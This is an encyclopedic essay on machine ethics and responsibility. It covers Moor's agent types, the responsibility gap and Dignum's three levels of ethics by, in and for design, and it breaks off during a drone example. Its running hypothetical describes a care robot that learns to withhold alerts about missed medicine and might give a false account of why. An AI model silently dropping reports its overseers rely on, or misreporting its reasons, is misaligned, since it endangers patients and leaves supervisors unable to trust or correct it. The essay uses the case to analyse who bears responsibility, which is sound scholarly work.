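# Ethics of designers and ethics of machines: Dignum's taxonomy and its extension to service providers and regulators

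## Machine ethics before 2017 and the question of who the moral agent is

Machine ethics is research on making machines behave ethically. It is younger and narrower than the ethics of technology, which mostly concerns the people who design, sell, run and regulate machines. Both fields are relevant when an artificial system causes harm, because someone then has to decide whether to examine the conduct of the machine (the ethics of machines) or of the people behind it (the ethics of designers). In 2018 the computer scientist Virginia Dignum sorted work on ethics and AI into three levels, and others later added users, service providers and regulators to the parties under examination. By 2018 philosophers had argued for well over a decade about whether a machine could be a moral agent, and most of the positions still in use come from that debate.

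A hypothetical case helps distinguish the positions. An old woman lives alone with a care robot that gives her heart tablets every morning and is supposed to alert a nurse if she stops taking them. She stops taking them, the robot sends no alert, and nine days later she is in hospital. A manufacturer designed the robot, which runs on another firm's AI model. A care company operates it in her flat, and a public authority licensed it for use in private homes.

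In philosophy, a moral agent is an entity that can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is one that others can treat well or badly. The woman is clearly a moral patient, but whether the robot is a moral agent is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people use the word "responsibility" both when looking back to settle who was at fault and when looking forward to settle what duties someone has. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others, with consequences if the account is inadequate. For example, the authority might have to explain to a court why it licensed this robot. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss, and the law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing wrong. The ethicist Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, noted that people sometimes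 use these words interchangeably and sometimes use them for different things. Some of the disagreements below are partly about which one a writer means.

Judging a machine's behaviour is also separate from blaming someone for it. Anyone can judge that the robot's silence fell short of the standard that a carer reports missed medicine. To assign blame, they must also identify a party who deserves censure. The woman's family, the manufacturer and the care company could all agree that the robot fell short and still disagree about who is to blame.

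### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published the classification that most later writers start from. He restated it in a newsletter article, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), and for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's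 robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

The care robot could fall under any of these types except the last. If it merely dispenses tablets, it is an impact agent. If it also follows a fixed rule to send a message after two missed doses, it is an implicit agent. It would be an explicit agent if it could weigh the woman's wish for privacy against the danger to her heart, and reach a different answer when the missed tablet was a vitamin. Moor conceded that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He also recognised implicit unethical agents, such as a home computer that sends spam because of a virus.

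Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents. He thought full agency was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and implicit agency too modest. He proposed testing a robot's ethical competence by either comparing its decisions with human ones or asking it for justifications, and he preferred the justifications because humans disagree so much about the right decisions. Competence would not settle whether to use the robot, though. A woman might reasonably want to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were able to choose it for her.

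Moor wrote little about responsibility. In his view, a robot short of full agency would have no rights, so people could treat it as the cause of what went wrong and then repair or reprogram it. This settles what to do with the care robot on the tenth day but leaves open who owes the woman an explanation. People concerned with that question still use Moor's types, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed their value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

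The vague boundary between implicit and explicit agents causes problems for the law. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, tried to make it more precise. They object that Moor bases the distinction on how the machine reasons, which regulators often cannot inspect in a complex and opaque system. They also object that he never defines "ethical". They define it as meeting a concrete set of expectations, regardless of which ethical theory, if any, the machine contains.

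On their account, an agent meets an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate that expectation. An explicit agent relies on its own judgement to meet the expectation, so it might fail. They turn this distinction into two conditions that an outside observer can apply. Let A be the set of options open to the agent at some moment.

- Condition I: some theory picks out a subset E of A as the ethical actions, and this theory predicts the agent's behaviour at least partly, and better than any other known theory does.
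- Condition II: nobody can guarantee that the agent will always choose an action in E.

A learning algorithm whose behaviour fits no theory of ethical action fails condition I because it has autonomy but no discernible ethics. A machine proven never to leave E fails condition II. So does a program that receives a table of outcomes, each with a number, and picks the largest total, even though it may look utilitarian from outside. A person who tries to apply utilitarian principles but keeps getting the arithmetic wrong can still be an explicit utilitarian.

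This matters in law. A toaster that electrocutes its owner has malfunctioned, and product liability rules cover it. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat a simple robotic floor cleaner the same way: if it pushes a toddler down the stairs, any blame falls on humans, perhaps the developers or the parents. If a cleaner that can reason about toddlers and generally avoids pushing them pushes one anyway, the accident alone doesn't prove a defect. The question is then whether the machine had a good excuse, judged by a standard closer to the due care that courts expect of people. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues suggest that blame might then fall on the company responsible for the ethical reasoning component, or possibly on the agent itself as a proxy for several stakeholders. In the care-robot case, that company could well be the firm behind the AI model, which has had no contact with the woman and may not know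 that the robot exists.

Their distinction has an odd consequence. If the manufacturer improves the care robot until the manufacturer can prove that it always reports a missed dose, condition II reclassifies the robot from an explicit to an implicit ethical agent. This makes decent sense as a way of sorting cases for lawyers, because a court can hold a manufacturer to a guarantee, though it would be perverse as a ranking of moral achievement.

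### Moral agents without responsibility

Moor reserved full moral agency for beings with minds. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had already concluded, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Their argument rests on the level of abstraction, their term for a choice of which features of a system to observe. At a given level, they count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its own state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability). The same system may therefore be an agent at one level but not at another. They illustrate this with Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that Donald Michie devised around 1961 to learn noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and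 each bead for a move. After a defeat the operator removes the beads for the moves that led to it, and after a win adds more beads for the moves that were played. Menace counts as an agent when an observer sees only the results of many games, because it then appears to change its own way of playing. If the observer can also see into the boxes, it no longer meets the adaptability condition, because the procedure for adding and removing beads is fixed.

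Floridi and Sanders count any agent as a moral agent if it can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. Security footage from a hospital might show two carers, one human and one software, who respond to a patient, change course as her condition changes, and learn from earlier treatments. One kills her and the other cures her, but the footage does not reveal which carer is the human. Anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence has to call the software one too.

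They also offer a measure of how good such an agent is, using a function f of whatever is observable at the chosen level and a tolerance t. The agent is morally good as long as f never exceeds t, and evil if some action pushes f above t. For the care robot, f might be the share of missed doses that go unreported and t one in a thousand. People have to choose t by moral judgement, so the measure still depends on human ethics.

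Floridi and Sanders grant that nobody can sensibly scold a piece of software, but they deny that this matters, because they see identifying the source of a wrong as a separate task from deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, is the source of something good when it saves lives, but the search is a game to the dog and nobody thinks it morally responsible. Confusingly, they use the word "accountable" for being the source of a good or bad action. The care robot is accountable for its silence in this sense, though not in the ordinary sense of having to explain itself and face consequences. They would treat a bad artificial agent much as antivirus software treats an infected file, by repairing, isolating or deleting it.

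Floridi and Sanders's view is attractive because it lets people identify a system as the source of a wrong and act on it immediately. Large teams write software, often using components made elsewhere, and maintainers keep changing it after release. A search for one guilty programmer may therefore find nobody while the system continues to do harm.

The difficulty is choosing the level of abstraction. The robot is a moral agent to the woman's daughter, who sees only what it does, but it may be a mechanism to an engineer who can read the complete program, like Menace with the boxes open. The robot's moral status then depends partly on how much its manufacturer discloses, which is a strange basis for moral status. Floridi and Sanders can answer that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. But then the purpose determines the level, and if the purpose is to decide who should answer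 for the missed tablets, it is hard to see why anyone would choose a level that leaves out the manufacturer.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) used the same levels of abstraction to show differences between humans and computers. It also raised a question that Floridi and Sanders had not explored in depth, which is whether an agent that changes its own program could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for it. The older objection that machines lack minds also persists. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary exact duplicates of people that feel nothing, and denies that algorithms are moral agents.

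### Machines that carry their makers' intentions

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argues that computers are moral entities but never moral agents, at least on their own. This position rejects the choice between calling computers moral agents and treating them as morally neutral.

She begins with the conditions that philosophers usually set for an action. The agent must have internal mental states, including an intending to act, and these must cause outward behavior that affects someone it can help or harm. She grants that a computer meets all of these conditions except having the mental states. The intending to act matters most to her because she locates freedom there. For example, two men may have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, and each may have a gun within reach, but only one forms the intending to shoot.

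Defenders of machine agency reply that some learning systems are also non-deterministic, and so in a way free. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally. This is the weaker half of her case, because ignorance is a poor basis for concluding that computers can never be moral agents. A defender could cite the same ignorance as a reason to keep the question open.

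Johnson argues that when designers set an artefact up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, they put some of their own intentionality into it, and that this intentionality remains after their work is done. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. Nobody intended the child's death and nobody was operating the mine, but the intentions of the designers and soldiers explain why the mine was in that field and why a footstep set it off. She also considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns better methods as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson holds that the learning does not change her argument, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, and the designer and user put other people's property at risk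 by releasing something they do not understand. In her view, designer, artefact and user act together, and a moral evaluation should consider each of them.

She can therefore reply to Floridi and Sanders that a level of abstraction separating a machine from the people who design and use it may serve other purposes, but is the wrong level for deciding about moral agency. Brey (2014) reached a similar position. He calls the components of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", which lets an artefact matter morally without being an agent. He expects that even future robots capable of moral deliberation will probably lack important features of human agents.

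Johnson's scheme, which includes a designer and a user, has too few roles for the care robot case. The case involves a manufacturer, a model supplier, a care company and a licensing authority, and it isn't obvious whether the user is the care company or the woman.

### The responsibility gap

Johnson treats learning as a detail, but Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it breaks the ordinary way of assigning blame. His premise is that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.

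With ordinary machines, he continues, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for using it within that specification. An operator who burns the house down with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because explosions are not part of anyone's understanding of how to use a candle. Some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, the technician is not to blame and society absorbs the loss.

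Matthias next considers a machine that changes its own rules while it works. He imagines an adaptive lift in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a good deal of money is lost. Because the lift had adjusted itself to the traffic in the building, its manufacturer could not have predicted this particular failure and so, by the premise about control, cannot justly be blamed for it.

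Matthias supports this with a history of programming in which each stage passes some control from the programmer to the machine and its surroundings. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every statement, and any error is the programmer's own. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer controls the order in which things happen but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical connection weights that, on Matthias's account, nobody can interpret directly, so the programmer has to run test cases and observe the results. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, takes place where the system operates, so tests go out of date as the system changes, and mistakes become a condition of learning rather than a flaw in the product. In genetic programming, a simulated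 evolution produces the program itself. An agent that moves about on its own acts out of its maker's sight.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to refuse to use such machines, because tasks like traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that someone can verify. This leaves the responsibility gap, a class of harmful machine actions for which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

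The care robot easily fits this description. Suppose it learned over several months that this woman often takes her tablets late and that the nurse dismisses its reports about her, and it gradually stopped sending them. No engineer wrote that rule, and the nurse did not know that ignoring the reports was teaching the robot to stop sending them.

Robert Sparrow argued similarly in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one could be responsible for what they do. Others disputed the premise that responsibility requires control. Johnson reports that Santoro and colleagues pointed to strict liability, which already holds people legally responsible for outcomes they could not control, and that Nagenborg and colleagues regarded responsibility for risky products as part of an engineer's profession. Peter Asaro examined product liability, the law of agency and other existing rules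 that courts might extend to learning machines.

Johnson thought that these replies did not challenge the underlying assumption that technology simply arrives and people discover afterwards that nobody is in charge of it. She and Merel Noorman set out an alternative in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), which they had presented in draft at a workshop in 2013. They argue that if a responsibility gap ever opens, it will be because people decided to release a system without knowing how it would behave and without arrangements that make someone answer for it, not because the machine is complex. Matthias had come close to this argument, which is central for Johnson and Noorman, in a footnote. He allows there that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate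 matter and does not pursue it.

Johnson and Noorman use the term "responsibility practices" for the established ways in which a community understands and distributes responsibility, from laws and training manuals to a reprimand from the boss. Their example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine. The engineers must ensure that the robot is adequately tested, the hospital must train the people who operate and maintain it, and the buyer must check that it will not conflict with the hospital's other procedures. Johnson and Noorman want such duties settled early, while the design can still change, for instance by adding a recorder that lets investigators reconstruct an accident. They also want people to use the word "autonomous" carefully, because a drone that can take off and land unaided is very different from one that picks its own targets, and a loose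 description obscures the role of the human operators.

This is a good reply to the claim that a gap is inevitable, but a less complete reply to Matthias's worry about justice, because people can arrange responsibility badly. The care company could write into the night nurse's contract that she answers for everything the robot does. That would close the gap on paper but put the blame on someone with no control over the machine. A fair arrangement has to give each party duties it can carry out. The manufacturer can decide whether a robot may learn to withhold reports, and the care company can have someone read the log once a week. Each can justly be blamed for neglecting its duty, even though neither could have predicted the robot's silence on any particular morning.

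The dispute has since split into separate questions about different kinds of responsibility. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI leaves no gap in culpability, the backward-looking kind that concerned Matthias, but does leave gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. On that view, the woman's family might well find someone to blame but still get no proper explanation from any of the four organisations. If all four did their duties with reasonable care, her case starts to resemble that of the vehicle in the Martian sandstorm, where the remaining question is who pays.

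## Dignum's three levels, 2017 to 2019

Johnson and Noorman wanted people to settle their duties before they release a system. Virginia Dignum's three levels are one way to list the work this involves, from programming the machine to certifying its engineers. She developed them between 2017 and 2019, first at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and then at Umeå University in Sweden, and changed what each level covered as she did.

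### Before the levels had names

Dignum (2017) first made this division, without naming its parts, in the conference paper *Responsible Autonomy*. She argued that moral, legal and social values should enter AI in both the process of designing a system and the algorithms the system uses to make decisions. She later called these ethics in design and ethics by design. The paper was about how machines deliberate, so she left out regulation and codes of conduct, which later became most of the third level.

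For the design process, Dignum recommended value-sensitive design, an established method in which designers ask a system's stakeholders which values matter to them, then turn the answers into technical requirements. This produces a hierarchy of values, norms and requirements. In the care-robot case, the value might be the woman's health, the norm that a carer reports missed medicine, and the requirement that the robot messages the nurse within an hour of a second missed dose. Each norm or requirement exists for the sake of the item above it, and meeting the requirement counts as following the norm. Because the designers record this hierarchy, the woman's family could later find out whether the manufacturer never thought of the norm, or thought of it and chose a poor requirement.

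Dignum also distinguished four ways of arranging who makes a decision with moral weight.

- Human control: the robot reports every missed dose and the nurse decides what to do.
- Regulation, which in this paper is broader than law: people arrange the machine's surroundings so that it never faces a moral choice. Dignum's example is a smart highway, where the road infrastructure controls the cars. A domestic equivalent would be a tablet box that sets off the nurse's pager whenever a compartment is still full at noon.
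- An artificial moral agent: the robot itself weighs the woman's privacy against her health, and can explain its decision in moral terms.
- Random choice: the machine picks blindly, on the grounds that it is wrong to choose deliberately between two wrongs. Dignum thought that this left no room for accountability or responsibility, which seems too generous to whoever installed the random number generator.

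She lists a dilemma very close to the care robot's, in which a health-care robot has to choose between what its user wants and the best care. She also cites an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people expect robots to act in a dilemma, and blame them less than humans for acting and more for failing to act. If this holds outside the laboratory, the woman's family may judge the robot's silence more harshly than they would a night nurse's.

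### The three definitions

Dignum named the levels in 2018, in an editorial for a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*.

Dignum defines ethics by design as the technical integration of ethical reasoning into the behaviour of an artificial autonomous system. Programmers would do this work on the machine itself. In the care robot, the result would be software that compares the woman's wish to be left alone with the danger of a missed heart tablet and decides whether to tell the nurse.

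Ethics in design consists of regulatory and engineering methods for analysing the ethical implications of AI systems as they join or replace existing social structures. It applies to the system in its setting, and the work would fall to engineers, outside analysts and public authorities. The robot replaces part of a nurse's round. A nurse who brings tablets also notices that the woman has lost weight or that the flat is cold, and someone doing this analysis would ask who will notice these things now. The analysis could also include a trial long enough to show that the robot stops reporting when the nurse ignores it.

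Ethics for design consists of codes of conduct, standards and certification, which are meant to ensure the integrity of the people who develop and use AI systems, from the first research to everyday management. It works through professional associations, standards bodies and certifiers. A code of conduct might oblige an engineer who saw the robot withhold reports in a trial to tell someone who could delay its release. Since the definition includes users, a certificate could also require the care company to train its night staff. Dignum describes the work at each level but doesn't say who should do it, so the parties named here are only the natural candidates.

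Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. A manufacturer might build a robot that reasons well about privacy and health, and still hide a bad trial result from the licensing authority. Scrupulous engineers with good methods might also decide that the robot should report every missed dose without reasoning about ethics.

Dignum also sorted the special issue's five papers by level. She placed three under ethics by design: Peter Vamplew and colleagues on machines with several competing objectives, Vincent Bonnemains and colleagues on formal models that judge whether a decision is acceptable, and Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz on systems that keep testing themselves in simulated worlds. She placed the other two mostly under ethics in design and partly under "Ethics for Designers": Iyad Rahwan's proposal for an algorithmic social contract and Joanna Bryson's argument against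 making machines into moral agents or patients.

The sorting of papers into the three levels is less precise than the definitions of the levels. Arnold and Scheutz's self-testing could count as an engineering method of evaluation, which would make it ethics in design. Bryson's paper is a moral argument about what to build and is hard to see as a method.

As that label suggests, the name of the third level varied. Dignum writes "Ethics for Design" in the editorial's definition and "Ethics for Designers" when she sorts the papers. Slides for two of her talks, the undated *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* and a 2019 set with the same title, have "Design(ers)". "For Designers" is the more misleading version, because the definition also covers users.

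A looser wording, "the ethics of designers, of machines, of artificial agents", does not appear in the editorial or the slides, and its origin is unclear. Dignum comes nearest to it in the 2019 slides, where one heading pairs "by design" with artificial agents and another pairs "for design(ers)" with people. The wording summarizes her levels poorly because machines and artificial agents both belong to ethics by design, and it omits ethics in design.

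Besides changing the name, Dignum moved regulation to a different level. In the editorial, regulatory methods belong to ethics in design. In the slides, regulation appears under "for design(ers)", with certification, standards and conduct, and ethics in design means making sure that development processes take account of ethical and social implications. Dignum's 2019 book, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar arrangement. According to Yorke-Smith (2020), a reviewer at Delft, three successive chapters cover the processes for designing and using AI, ethical reasoning by the systems themselves, and mechanisms to keep everyone involved acting responsibly. The mechanisms are regulation, certification and codes of conduct. Yorke-Smith would have liked case studies, and noted that the book does not discuss how people should act in practice.

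The later arrangement is tidier, with one level each for the process, the machine and the people. But it puts the authority that licensed the care robot on the same level as the engineers and care staff whose conduct the authority has to check.

### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum wanted AI systems to rest on the principles of accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). In *Responsible Autonomy* she presents them as an extension of autonomy, interactivity and adaptability, the properties Floridi and Sanders required of an agent. Accountability means people can derive and explain a decision from the algorithms and data behind it, which requires the system to represent the moral values and social norms that apply where it operates. Responsibility means a clear chain from the decision to the user, owner, manufacturer, developer and anyone else who contributed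 to it. Transparency means people can inspect how the algorithms work and where the data came from.

*Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018), which came out of a workshop in October 2017, revised these definitions. It defines accountability as a system's need to explain and justify its decisions to its users and others it deals with. Responsibility covers the capability of the AI system and the role of the people who interact with it. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system decides and learns, and it also covers data governance.

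If someone asks the care robot on the tenth day why it sent no alert, and it answers that the nurse had dismissed its last fourteen reports, that answer is accountability in the 2018 sense. Transparency would let an investigator read the log, repeat the learning process and get the same result. Without it, the robot's answer might be plausible but false, and nobody could check. Responsibility would link the missing alert to the nurse who dismissed the reports, the engineers who let the robot learn from dismissals and the care company that never read the log.

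Later in *Responsible Autonomy*, Dignum also uses "accountability" and "responsibility" in a more ordinary way. She links accountability to answerability, blame and liability, and defines responsibility as being in charge of something or being its cause. On these definitions, she describes a machine that makes its own decisions as "not accountable but responsible", because it caused the outcome but cannot answer for it. She contrasts this with chief executives who have claimed to be accountable for business decisions but not responsible for possible fraud. Floridi and Sanders had used the words in almost the opposite way, calling a machine that is the source of a harm accountable but not responsible.

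In a table in the same paper, Dignum then assigns accountability to the artificial moral agent after all, "by explanation", along with responsibility "by deliberation". The two passages may be about different machines, since the first concerns learning algorithms that cannot explain their decisions and the second assumes a machine that can. This reading removes the contradiction only where accountability means explanation, because a robot that can explain itself still has no money to compensate the woman.

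### Who answers when the machine is the ethical agent

The 2018 workshop paper has the same problem. In it, Dignum and colleagues contrast two ways of making a system behave well. Under regulation, accountability, responsibility and transparency rest with the people and institutions that define and monitor the system's behaviour. Either a person supervises the system, or someone arranges its environment so that it cannot go wrong. Under ethics by design, they write, "the AI system is the ethical agent itself". Yet they conclude soon afterwards that humans must remain accountable, whether they designed or programmed the machine, customised and deployed it, or use it.

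Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because a machine could be an ethical agent without being accountable. Dignum and colleagues never write that accountability passes to the machine under ethics by design, although their contrast with regulation suggests it and Dignum's 2017 table explicitly includes it. But they define accountability as a *system's* need to explain its decisions, and accountability in that sense cannot remain with humans because they never had it.

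The easiest fix is to separate two parts of accountability. A machine may be able to explain a decision, but only people and organisations can face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. As Dignum and colleagues point out, nobody can fine a computer or put it in jail. They come close to this fix when they allow machines "some accountability", in the form of transparency and explanation, as long as it never replaces human responsibility or releases people from liability. The robot would then explain why it stayed silent, and the manufacturer or the care company would face any consequences.

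This makes the paper consistent, but it removes the reason people usually explain themselves with some care, which is that they will suffer if the explanation is bad. After the split, the party that would suffer does not give the explanation and may not understand the decision. If the robot gives a false reason for its silence, a care company without access to the learning process can do little except pass that reason on.

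It also remains unclear which humans should be held responsible. Dignum and colleagues sketch some duties: governments specify the ethical framework, companies ensure their products comply, developers find ways to check opaque systems, and users avoid misuse. But they join designers, deployers and users with the word "or", so the manufacturer, the care company and the nurse could each claim that someone else on the list is responsible.

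If humans stay accountable in both cases, the contrast with regulation is also smaller than it first appears, and lies mainly in who decides each time whether to send the alert. People still have to choose whether to delegate that decision to a machine, which Dignum and colleagues call an ethical decision itself. They add that people count as moral agents by default, whereas society should demand proof or certification of a machine's ethical reasoning. They also note that nobody has agreed what the proof should be. Ethics by design therefore depends on certification, which belongs to ethics for design.

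By 2019 Dignum had become much firmer about responsibility, writing in her book that it "can never lie with the AI system", because the system is an artefact that people built for a purpose. She wants a chain of responsibility that links a system's behaviour to people, even when its designers and deployers could not have anticipated that behaviour. She thus rejects Matthias's conclusion about the adaptive lift, but does not answer his premise that blame requires control. She also sees no need to make AI systems legal persons, because the companies and people they act for are legal persons already. When an AI system makes a medical diagnosis, her candidates for responsibility are the developer, the data providers, the makers of the sensors, the legislator who authorised the system and the user who accepted its decision. She admits that dividing responsibility correctly among them is not simple.

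The slides show a similar change. ART began in 2017 as a set of principles for systems that deliberate about ethics, but in the slides Dignum places it under ethics in design, as something for developers to build into their work.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, argue that building ethics into machines does not contradict Dignum's book. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat responsibility as a social role meant to encourage good behaviour in future. A machine can then be responsible for carrying out its task ethically, while the humans who create, deploy and regulate it keep ultimate responsibility for the whole arrangement. Dignum agrees that ultimate responsibility stays with humans, but denies that a machine can have any responsibility. The positions are therefore compatible only if "responsibility"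 means different things in each. It probably does, since Dignum is asking who must answer for a decision, while Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues are asking how to improve future decisions.

### Two meanings of "ethics by design"

In European research policy, "ethics by design" came to mean something that does not require the machine to reason about ethics. Brey and Dainow (2023), in *Ethics by design for artificial intelligence*, use the phrase for including ethical considerations throughout a technology's design and development. Their approach grew out of two EU-funded projects, and the European Commission adopted it in its ethics review of AI research projects. The phrase had gained political support in 2019, when the European Parliament resolved that any AI model in use should have ethics by design.

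The process has five steps:

1. Assessment: developers check the system's objectives against six values, which are human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. If an objective violates one of them, they should reconsider it.
2. Instantiation: they turn the values into requirements for this particular system.
3. Mapping: they translate the requirements into specific features and procedures.
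4. Application: they decide where each requirement fits into their own development method.
5. Implementation: they carry out the work, which takes up most of the effort.

For the care robot, the value of accountability might become a requirement that people can audit which reports it withholds. To meet that requirement, the design might include a log of every withheld report, and the team might then schedule a task to build and test the log before the first trial in a patient's home. Brey and Dainow prefer to give engineers ready-made tasks like this because they think engineers generally lack the skills for ethical analysis. For unusual problems, they recommend that an ethicist work with the team.

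Brey and Dainow require that a human always make the final decision on important personal, moral or political issues, though an AI system may make recommendations. A product can therefore have ethics by design in one sense but not the other. A robot that decides for itself whether the woman's privacy outweighs the danger to her heart has ethics by design in Dignum's sense, but probably breaks this requirement. The tablet box with the noon alarm has no ethical reasoning, so it fails Dignum's definition, but it could meet all of Brey and Dainow's requirements. In Dignum's terms, their process is mostly ethics in design.

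Brey and Dainow say the 2018 workshop paper defines ethics by design but doesn't develop an approach to it. This suggests that their own work supplies the missing approach, when it is mostly an approach to something else, though the term "ethics by design" was already ambiguous at the workshop. Marlies van Steenbergen spoke about the ethics of the design process, and Raja Chatila treated design methods and ethical reasoning by machines as two separate issues under the same heading.

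The workshop paper's formal definition covers both methods that let a machine reason about ethics and methods that guarantee it stays within moral bounds. By Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik's test, a machine that is completely guaranteed to stay within those bounds is only an implicit ethical agent. Slavkovik also co-wrote the workshop paper.

The machine sense is also still in use. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues called their machines "ethical by design" a year after Brey and Dainow's article. A care company that reads the phrase in a brochure would have to ask whether it describes the robot or the manufacturer's development process.

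### Other ways to divide AI ethics

In an essay in Revista IDEES, Pak-Hang Wong and Judith Simon use Dignum's levels to identify two responses to the value alignment problem, the problem of building autonomous AI that fits society's values. The first is ethics by design, which they equate with machine ethics. The second combines ethics in design with ethics for design. They call the second a "distributed ethics of AI" because many parties contribute to what a system does and so share responsibility for it.

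Wong and Simon prefer the distributed response. They agree that designers should build shared values into technology, but they object to handing ethical judgement to a machine, because doing so separates the judgement from the social circumstances that make a decision right or wrong. In one of their examples, residents of a city use a phone app to report damaged roads, and an algorithm ranks the repairs. If fewer people in the poorer districts have smartphones, the council will hear less about the roads there, and better ethical reasoning about the reports it does receive may not correct this.

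Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides the field without reference to Dignum, according to the questions that ethicists ask and the expertise they need:

- Ethics *and* AI compares a system's tasks and goals with moral commitments that exist independently of it, such as human rights. This takes little technical knowledge.
- Ethics *in* AI studies how to construct the internal parts of a system, such as its training data and learned model, so that they reflect given commitments.
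- Ethics *of* AI studies how AI systems and the shared practices of the places where people use them shape each other.

Ratti illustrates ethics of AI with an algorithm that estimated patients' health risks. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used health care spending as a sign of risk, which is reasonable only for people who can get care. An ethicist would have to know about both the algorithm and the patients' lives to foresee the problem. The care robot's silence similarly came from the robot's learning and the nurse's habits together.

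Ratti also uses the division to defend ethical principles against critics who find them too vague to follow. In his view, principles belong to ethics and AI, where they give a community general directions for working out its own standards. The critics are judging them by the aims of ethics in AI, which has to produce something engineers can build. The defence is fair, but it does not help the woman if nobody writes the standards.

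The table applies each division to five pieces of work on the care robot.

| Work on the care robot | Dignum's levels | Wong and Simon, Revista IDEES | Ratti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a machine should watch the woman at home at all | In design | Distributed ethics | Ethics and AI |
| Programming the robot to weigh her privacy against her health | By design | Machine ethics | Ethics in AI |
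| Changing the training so that ignored reports do not teach silence | In design | Distributed ethics | Ethics in AI |
| Studying how the robot and the nurse change each other's habits | In design | Distributed ethics | Ethics of AI |
| Binding the engineers to a code of conduct | For design | Distributed ethics | No clear place |

Dignum's ethics in design covers three rows that Ratti assigns to three different kinds of ethics. Ratti's division is more useful to a care company deciding whom to hire, because a philosopher with no technical training could do the first kind of work but not the third. However, it puts a robot that reasons about privacy in the same category as a correction to the robot's training, so it does not distinguish a machine that makes moral judgements from one that only behaves acceptably.

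He also has no category for designers' conduct. He mentions courses that teach ethics to engineers, but leaves them out because he thinks the work on them still needs more theory. Dignum's third level does cover designers' conduct. It would distinguish a manufacturer whose trial was too short from one whose engineers ran a good trial and concealed the result. Wong and Simon's distributed ethics does not make this distinction. Their two-way division is the coarsest of the three, but it isolates the most disputed row in the table, where the robot itself makes the moral judgement.

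## Building ethical reasoning into machines, and the dispute over whether to

Someone has to turn a woman's privacy and her health into rules or quantities before a robot can weigh one against the other. Researchers had several ways of doing this by 2018, when Dignum named the work "ethics by design". Some programmed ethical theories as formal tests, some kept separate scores for competing objectives, and others had a program learn from ethicists' verdicts. With all of these methods, a person still makes the moral choice, though often in a part of the program where few people would look for it.

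### A drone judged by three ethical theories

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, applied formal versions of three ethical theories to a hypothetical military drone. The drone is flying to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory in danger. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

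Bonnemains and colleagues describe the situation as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "humans safe" and "humans harmed". A decision leads to an event, which changes some of the facts. The designers mark the resulting facts as positive or negative, then program each ethical theory as a test that classifies a decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

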